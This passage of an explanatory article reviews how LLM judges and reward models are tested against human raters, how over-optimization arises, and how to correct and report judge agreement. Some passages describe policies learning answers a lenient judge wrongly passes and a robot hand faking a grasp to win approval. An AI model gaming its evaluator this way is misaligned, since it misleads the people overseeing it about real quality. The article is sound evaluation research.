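Picking the most accurate judge was better than picking at random, but often didn't give the best policy. Wen and colleagues ranked the policies from best (1) to worst, then averaged 1/rank for the policy from the most accurate judge. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for reinforcement learning, compared with an expected 0.31 for a random pick among nine policies.

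Judges with similar accuracy often led to very different results. In the simplest theory, where a judge's score is the true score plus independent normal noise, this could not happen. Accuracy would fix the share of any rise in the judge's score that is real. Wen and colleagues compute the relationship numerically, but it simplifies to

real share = cos²(π × accuracy)

At an accuracy of 68%, 29% of the rise would be real, compared with 50% at an accuracy of 75% and 90% at an accuracy of 90%. Some of the actual results were far from this curve. When the reward model with no flipped labels served as the truth, the true score hardly fell however many answers the researchers drew. When the reward model with 15% of labels flipped served as the truth, the true score fell for nearly every judge, including judges of similar accuracy.

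The design shows that accuracy alone can't determine the outcome. If reward models A and B agree on 80% of pairs, each is 80% accurate when the other is treated as the truth. Yet using A as the judge when B was the truth often gave a different result from using B as the judge when A was the truth. Accuracy gives no extra weight to the top answers, which matter most in optimization, and it doesn't measure the spread of a judge's scores, which Razin and colleagues studied.

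Wen and colleagues looked for a better test. The table gives the Spearman correlation of several measures with the share of possible gain.

| Measure of the judge | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench's own pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on two sampled answers per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on five sampled answers per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

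Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation by only 0.02 to 0.03, although five answers make ten pairs. For a fixed total number of answers, more answers per prompt were generally better than more prompts, but people would then have to make more comparisons. When the researchers simulated noisy raters and fixed the number of comparisons, more answers per prompt still helped somewhat for best-of-n but had no clear advantage for reinforcement learning.

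The choice of test answers mattered at least as much. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs combined a top answer with a middling one, presumably because training moves the policy toward the top of the range. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs combined a middling answer with a poor one. Of five sources of test answers, the policy itself gave the highest correlation for reinforcement learning (0.65) but the lowest for best-of-n (0.64).

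### When a better benchmark score stops helping

Wen and colleagues' reward models differed mainly in their label noise. *RewardBench 2* covers a more varied set of reward models and measures the results with standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, such as factuality and safety. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

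Benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results well. Each of 113 reward models chose among 16 answers from the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average test result of its chosen answers was 0.87.

They also trained that language model by reinforcement learning with 17 of the reward models. Its average test score was 54.1 before this training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data scored 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the language model to about the level of the DPO version.

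This plateau may partly reflect how the researchers measured the results. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from runs with several training settings, which would hide any over-optimization that a weaker judge caused later in training.

Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse in training than the plateau would suggest. The largest drops came when the reward model and the policy had different origins, for example when the reward model was built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, even though that model shares a base model with the policy, Tulu 3, and differs only in its later training. Results also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. *RewardBench 2* therefore recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the reward model. The experiments covered only 17 reward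 models, so it is hard to say how general this is, and best-of-n showed no such problem.

### What a simulated human leaves out

The studies by Gao, Aouad, Wen and their colleagues all used a reward model as the ground truth, and the DPO study used GPT-4. *RewardBench 2* relied mostly on tests with known answers. None of these experiments had people judge whether the final answers were better.

A simulated human can judge answers differently from real people. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, and the simulated human gave it 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was about a tornado, and the simulated human gave it −0.34, which looks like over-optimization. But among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole that lets water into its cavity, and the simulated human gave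 it 0.55, more than it gave the correct answer.

The simulated human and the judge are also usually the same kind of model, and may share mistakes that people would not make. If both overrate confident nonsense, the nonsense would count as an improvement, and over-optimization would look milder than it is. Gao and colleagues also point out that the labels people give can differ from what they want. In an older experiment, a robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped a ball, because that was enough to win the approval of the people watching. Experiments with a simulated human can't reproduce that error, because the simulated human's scores are treated as true by definition.

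### Training runs that people rated

Frick and colleagues' experiment, in which Chatbot Arena users voted on nine trained models, avoided these problems. A smaller comparison by Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, also avoided them. They used reinforcement learning to train Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, with four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. Three postgraduates then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences.

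| Reward model | Accuracy | Trained model wins | Ties | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

More accurate judges produced models that won more often, but judges of similar accuracy again produced different results. Ziya and Pythia were two points apart in accuracy and 22 points apart in wins. Most surprisingly, Beaver was less accurate than a coin flip, yet the model trained on its scores won twice as often as it lost, probably because it was compared with old answers from the dataset. Without results for Alpaca before this training, we can't tell whether Beaver's scores improved or harmed it.

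The accuracy column doesn't measure agreement with people, either, because Liu, Yi and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the dataset. In 29% of the training pairs they kept, GPT-4 preferred the answer that people had rejected. Starling had learned from GPT-4's rankings, which probably raised its accuracy. The same problem weakens their test of label noise. DPO on the relabeled data gave better models than DPO on the original human labels, but a larger Starling model evaluated them.

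In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained language models to give writers feedback, using human labels at both the start and the end of the experiment. They built three small reward models from 1,920 pieces of feedback that people had rated. One scored priority (whether the feedback addresses the story's biggest problem), one specificity to the story, and one actionability (whether following the advice would improve the story). The training reward was the average of the three scores.

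After training, five people with writing or editing experience rated 600 pieces of feedback, 150 each from the untrained Gemma 2 9B, a version trained on all three scores, a version trained on actionability alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings, measured on held-out feedback before training and on the 600 pieces afterwards. The last two columns give the change from the untrained Gemma to the version trained on all three scores, with human ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

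| Quality | Reward model, before | Reward model, after | LLM judges, after | Rise in reward score | Rise in human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Actionability | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

All three correlations fell by more than a third. Over-optimization could have caused this, but so could the change of raters or the longer stories in the second set. Bunched ratings in the second set could also have lowered the correlations, especially for specificity, where every version of Gemma averaged above 4.8 out of 5.

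The reward models still matched human judgments better than a majority vote of three LLM judges with 27 to 72 billion parameters. On overall constructiveness, the correlation was 0.43 for the reward models and 0.38 for the vote, a gap that could be due to chance. The gaps were larger on specificity and actionability, but that comparison puts the LLM judges at a slight disadvantage because they gave one overall verdict on each pair instead of rating each quality. The judges were 2024 models, so these results are not evidence against current ones.

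To some extent, human ratings improved more when the reward model was more accurate. The reward model for priority was the least accurate, and the score it gave rose by 0.20 while human raters saw no improvement. The one for actionability was more accurate, and human ratings rose by more than half as much as its score, if the two scales are comparable.

People rated the constructiveness of the untrained model's feedback at 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.69 for the version trained on all three scores and 4.01 for the version trained on actionability alone. They also rated the actionability-only version higher than the three-score version on priority, 4.45 to 4.24, although the reward model for priority had scored it lower. Stahl and colleagues chose the actionability-only version for human rating because LLM judges ranked it highest, so its lead may be partly luck. Still, adding two more scores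 to the reward, one of them from a weak judge, seems to have made the feedback worse.

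## How to test, correct and report a judge's agreement

No agreement measure has a built-in passing score, so a developer can't tell from a kappa of 0.6 whether a judge can replace people. The developer can get a yes-or-no answer by testing the judge against the people it would replace, on the same items. A judge that fails can still save some human labeling if people label a sample of the answers and the developer uses those labels to correct the judge's average.

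### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) treats the decision to use a judge as a choice between the judge and one more human rater. The test needs at least three people who label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. It leaves out each person in turn and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that person is closer to the remaining people. The closer one is whichever matches more of the others' labels, if the labels are categories, or has the smaller root-mean-square distance from them, if they are ratings.

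Suppose three people label 100 answers as acceptable or not, and the test leaves out one of them, Ann. She and the judge match the other two people equally well on 85 answers, the judge matches them better on 6, and Ann matches them better on 9. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as Ann on 91% of answers, and Ann is at least as good as the judge on 94%.

Ann is slightly better, but she also costs far more. The test therefore gives the judge an allowance, ε, and the judge beats Ann if a t-test shows that

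judge's share > Ann's share − ε

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an ε of 0.15, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001 and the judge wins. With 0.1, the p-value is about 0.04, which is too high after correcting for three comparisons. The judge passes overall if it beats at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Two couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on two of the datasets. The table shows the results for prompts that contained only instructions.

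| Dataset | What people judged | People | ε | Models that passed | Highest share of people beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | How two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 | 50% |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 | 75% |
| MT-Bench | Which chatbot did better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Framing | How articles frame climate change | 4 skilled workers | 0.15 | 5 of 6 | 100% |
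| CEBaB-A | Opinions on aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 | 90% |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled workers | 0.15 | 2 of 6 | 92% |
| CEBaB-S | Star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 | 90% |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled workers | 0.15 | 2 of 4 | 100% |
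| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 | 66% |

At least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. Two models also passed on SummEval when the prompt included four labeled examples, probably because the examples showed how high people's scores usually were. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made the results worse.

No model passed on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4 had earlier agreed with people there about as often as people agreed with one another. Failing is weak evidence that a judge is worse than people, because a judge fails unless the data show it is good enough. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, a judge exactly as accurate as the people passed with fewer than 50 items when ε was 0.2, but did not pass when ε was below 0.1. On MT-Bench, each expert had labeled only about 82 comparisons, and usually only one other expert had labeled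 the same ones.

### What a pass doesn't prove

The result depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four models, almost every model passed on every dataset when it was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05. A developer who chooses ε after seeing the results can therefore get nearly any answer. Even if ε is chosen fairly, a pass means only that the judge isn't much worse than a person.

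The result also depends on the human raters. Careless raters are easier for a judge to beat, although their noise makes any win harder to establish. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed, and to use a smaller ε if they agreed poorly. They also prove that the ideal judge for categories always gives the majority's label. The test therefore can't detect a mistake that most of the panel makes, and the problem that Guerdan and colleagues raised about items with several reasonable labels applies to it too.

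A poor judge can pass the test when the labels are skewed. On SummEval, Mistral-v3 had a correlation of 0.12 with the experts, the lowest of the six models, but it was the best judge by Calderon and colleagues' measure. The experts had given 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. Giving more weight to items with rare labels reduces this problem. Testing each quality separately also helps, since an overall result can hide large differences between qualities. On the skin lesions, for example, every model passed on color but had trouble with shape.

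Matching one person is a lower standard than replacing a panel, because different people's mistakes partly cancel when a developer averages their labels, while a judge can repeat the same mistake on 10,000 answers. On each of Tang and Qu's two sets of grammar tests, the best LLM judge was about as good as one person at finding faulty pairs, and no judge was as good as three people.

### Correcting a pass rate

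Suppose a judge passes 70% of a model's answers. It passes 90% of the answers that people would pass (its sensitivity) and fails 70% of the answers that people would fail (its specificity). Collot and colleagues' formula gives the rate that such a judge will report. Solving it for the true rate gives

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which is (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 66.7%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and it has long been used to correct medical screening tests. Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation* (2026) applies it to records that a language model has labeled.

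Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. This judge overestimates models with a true rate below 75% and underestimates those above it. It would score a model with a true rate of 50% at 60%, and one with a true rate of 90% at 84%, reducing the 40-point gap between them to 24 points.

Some judges shrink the measured difference between two models much more. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, describes 14 language models that judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They passed over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. With rates of 96% and 25%, a true difference of 10 points between two models would be measured as about 2. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that,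 in the same study, using a little human data to correct the judges worked better than any way of combining their votes.

The corrected rate is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from answers that people have labeled. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the judge's pass rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People passed m₁ of the labeled answers and failed m₀.

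In the example, suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers and the judge scores so many that the sampling error in its pass rate is negligible. The corrected rate then has a 95% margin of error of 8.3 points, while the pass rate from the 200 human labels alone has a margin of only 6.5 points. The correction removes the judge's bias but adds so much uncertainty that the developer would do better without the judge.

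The formula is more useful when a developer wants to reuse the human labels. It needs only the judge's error rates, so labels from one model's answers can correct another model's score, even if the second model is much better. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays unbiased in this case, while several other methods don't. But it works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, and GenEval's errors on newer image generators suggest that they often aren't. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a related method that lets the error rates differ between groups of answers.

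### Prediction-powered estimation

If people can label a random sample of the answers under evaluation, a simpler correction is usually better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe the method, called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

For example, a judge might pass 70% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200, it passes 138 and people pass 132, so its pass rate is 3 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting this difference from 70% gives an estimated human pass rate of 67% for the full set. The method also works for ratings.

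With a weak judge, adding the full correction can make the estimate noisier than the human labels alone. If the judge's labels vary as much as people's, this happens whenever their correlation, r, is below 0.5. A refined version therefore gives the judge less weight when r is low. With the best weight and unlimited judge scores, the variance is

(1 − r²) × variance of the human labels / number of human labels

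so 100 human labels are worth 100 / (1 − r²).

| Correlation with human labels | What 100 human labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human labels saves a developer a quarter of those labels, and one with a correlation of 0.3 saves less than a tenth. Noise in the labels also limits the savings. If individual ratings have a reliability of 0.49, even a perfect judge has a correlation of only 0.7 with them, so it can at most roughly double the value of the ratings.

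The judge that passes 70% of answers has a correlation of 0.62 with human labels, so all three methods can be compared on the same 200 human labels.

| Method | Margin of error | Human labels must come from |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.5 points | The answers under evaluation |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 8.3 points | Any answers on which the judge has the same error rates |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 5.1 points | The answers under evaluation |

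### How much human labeling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge scores.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. A judge that passed every answer would be just as accurate but would be useless. The most useful judge with this accuracy fails all 100 wrong answers and also 100 right ones, so half of its fails are mistakes. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, and combining them with 100 human labels estimates the model's accuracy as precisely as 180 human labels would alone.

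The proof covers yes/no verdicts, and a slightly weaker version covers judges that give finer scores. In tests on MT-Bench and the exam benchmark MMLU, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge saved more than half the labels only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Their result matters most for new models, which are often better than any available judge.

They also show why a judge with high agreement can still need correction. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of each model's answers could overestimate one model's score by 15 points and underestimate another's by 15, enough to reverse the order of two models that are almost 30 points apart.

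Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same mathematics into a way to plan a study. Kim's complaint is that researchers usually collect human ratings to check a judge, then discard the ratings and report only the judge's scores. Kim keeps the human ratings in the final estimate. Suppose a study would need n* human ratings without a judge. If the judge rates N items, Kim's formula can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings still needed:

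n = (1 − r²) / (1/n* − r²/N)

If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge (n* = 200) and r² is 0.7, a judge that rates 2,000 items reduces the human ratings needed to 65. The minimum is n* × (1 − r²), or 60, so having the judge rate more items would remove the need for at most five more human ratings. An r² of 0.7 is also optimistic, since it requires a correlation of 0.84. With a correlation of 0.5, the study would need at least 150 human ratings.

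People should rate more items from the groups on which the judge is weak. In one of Kim's examples, r² is 0.8 on half of 1,000 items and 0.3 on the other half. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings uses 94, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. By the same formula, sampling both halves equally would take about 101, only about seven more. Kim finds a saving of up to 13% when the judge is very good on one group and nearly useless on the other.

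The developer has to estimate r² from a small pilot study before choosing the sample size. If that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few human ratings.

### Why these corrections don't repair training

All of these methods correct an average, but training depends on the differences between individual scores. Subtracting 3 points from every score doesn't change which answer scores highest. The sensitivity-specificity formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, which only makes the differences larger. A developer may know that the judge passes 30% of bad answers without knowing which ones, so the policy still gets rewarded for them.

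Training the policy can also make the correction wrong. Suppose the policy learns to write a kind of bad answer that the judge usually passes, so specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.3 while sensitivity stays at 0.9. If the judge now passes 84% of answers, correcting with the old error rates gives a score of 90%, and the developer would think that training had succeeded, although only 70% of the answers are good.

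Labeling a new sample would give the right score, but the policy would already have learned the bad answers. Human labels can repair the training signal only if they change the scores of particular answers, as they do when developers retrain the reward model or use a learned correction like the one from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues.

### How researchers check judges now

Many researchers check their judges only where checking is easy. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in multilingual work or for languages with little training data. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two tested only its consistency, and eight did not check it.

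The figure of 23 overstates how thoroughly researchers tested their judges, because some tested a judge in only one of the languages they used it for. One judge scored dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but the researchers compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers with no check included languages with little data, such as Nepali and Yorùbá, where judges are probably least reliable. Fifteen of the 33 papers relied on a single family of models.

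*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 studies. In 13 of them, no human expert checked the judge. The median number of experts was three.

Even when experts check a judge, a paper can overstate the results. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The paper describes a kappa of 0.452 as "substantial", although that value is moderate on the usual scale. With two equally common labels, a sample of 50 would be consistent with a true kappa anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. The paper also reports p-values below 0.001 for its correlations, but these show only that the correlations aren't zero.

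Readers also need to know which labels came from people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality examples and that a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. Its agreement figures therefore mostly compare one model with another.

Human labels can be scarce because few people are qualified to give them. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) introduces SparseAlign, a method for assessing a judge with few human labels, because experts in old programming languages such as COBOL are hard to find. A study can also have many labels but few answers labeled by more than one person. Suppose 500 answers have one human label each and only 20 have a second. If agreement is 80% in both cases, the margin of error is 3.5 points for the judge's agreement with people but about 18 for people's agreement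 with each other. The developer can't tell whether the judge agrees with people more or less often than they agree with each other. Having everyone label the same small subset would help more than collecting one label each for another few hundred answers.

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges. As described by Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it recommends three checks:

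- running the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores change
- comparing it with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance
- using several judges, either with one criterion each or with at least two models scoring the same output

The comparison with experts is the most important of these. Google corrects for chance because a lenient judge can look accurate when most of the test answers are good. AICET found this weakness. The other two checks can expose an unstable judge but can't show that a stable one is right. Norman and colleagues' most repeatable judge had a strong position bias, and Kohli's nine judges were often unanimously wrong.

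### What a report should state

A reader should be able to tell from a report whether the result applies to their own use of the judge.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The task, and how the researchers chose the items | Removing easy or disputed items can change agreement by many points. |
| Who the raters were, and their instructions | The same judge can match experts and be unrelated to crowdworkers. |
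| How the study handled ties and unclear cases | Leaving out ties can make agreement look much higher. |
| Raw and chance-corrected agreement, with the counts | A judge that never flags anything can have high raw agreement, and the counts let readers calculate other measures. |
| Human-human agreement on the same items | A kappa of 0.5 may be poor on one task and near the ceiling on another. |
| Confidence intervals | Many checks use fewer than 100 items. |
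| Results for each important subgroup | A good average can hide a language or topic on which the judge fails. |
| The direction of the errors | Passing bad answers and failing good ones have different costs. |
| The judge's exact version and prompt | Either one can change the result. |
| A repeat check on the trained policy's answers | Training can lead the policy to answers that the judge misjudges. |

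The quality being judged and the way the judge is prompted can affect agreement more than one might expect. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which a judge's weighted kappa with experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points just by changing how it was prompted.

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) give an example of careful reporting in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning. They had GPT-5.4-mini grade solutions to law exam problems out of 100. To check its grades, they chose 45 solutions to 15 problems. For each problem, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person using AI and one from a language model. Three reviewers graded each solution without knowing who had written it.

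The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and its kappa on whether a solution should pass was 0.60. With 45 solutions, a rough calculation puts the true correlation between 0.60 and 0.86. The judge was neither too strict nor too generous on average, but its scores were typically off by 10.8 points.

The judge was probably about as close to the reviewers as they were to one another, even though its error looks large. The highest and lowest of the three reviewers' grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. If the grades are roughly normally distributed, one reviewer would typically differ from the average of the other two by about 14 points.

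Nagl and colleagues also ran the alternative annotator test on six judges. On solutions people wrote, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers and passed. On solutions written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers, and the other judges also did worse. This second result matters more because the benchmark exists mainly to rank language models, but 15 solutions, or about nine per reviewer, are too few for a reliable pass or fail. The researchers say the pass is uncertain too, because the 95% interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini would beat runs from 15% to 95%.

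A short report can cover all of this. Here is an invented example for a judge that decides whether a chatbot's answers follow a shop's refund policy.

> The judge passes or fails each answer. The attached file gives its exact model version, settings and full prompt, which the developers chose using a separate set of 150 answers. It was tested on 400 answers drawn at random from the 60,000 that the chatbot wrote in March. Three experienced support agents labeled all 400 separately, using the attached instructions. They had to choose pass or fail but could also mark an answer as unclear. At least two of them marked 12 answers as unclear, and leaving these out changes no result by more than a point. The judge agreed with the majority on 360 answers, or 90% (kappa 0.72, 95% interval 0.64 to 0.81). It agreed with a single agent 88% of the time (kappa 0.67), while two agents agreed with each other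 90% of the time (kappa 0.73). It passed 285 of the 300 good answers (95%, interval 92% to 97%) and failed 75 of the 100 bad ones (75%, interval 66% to 82%). It failed 66 of the 82 bad answers in English but only 9 of the 18 in Spanish. The judge passed 79% of all 60,000 answers, but its pass rate in the sample was 2.5 points too high, so the estimated true rate is 76.5%, give or take 3 points. The developers then trained the chatbot on the judge's verdicts, and the same agents labeled 200 of its new answers. The judge passed 184 of these (92%), but the agents passed only 140 (70%), and the judge failed only 14 of the 60 bad answers. The developers have withdrawn the new version and stopped using this judge for training.
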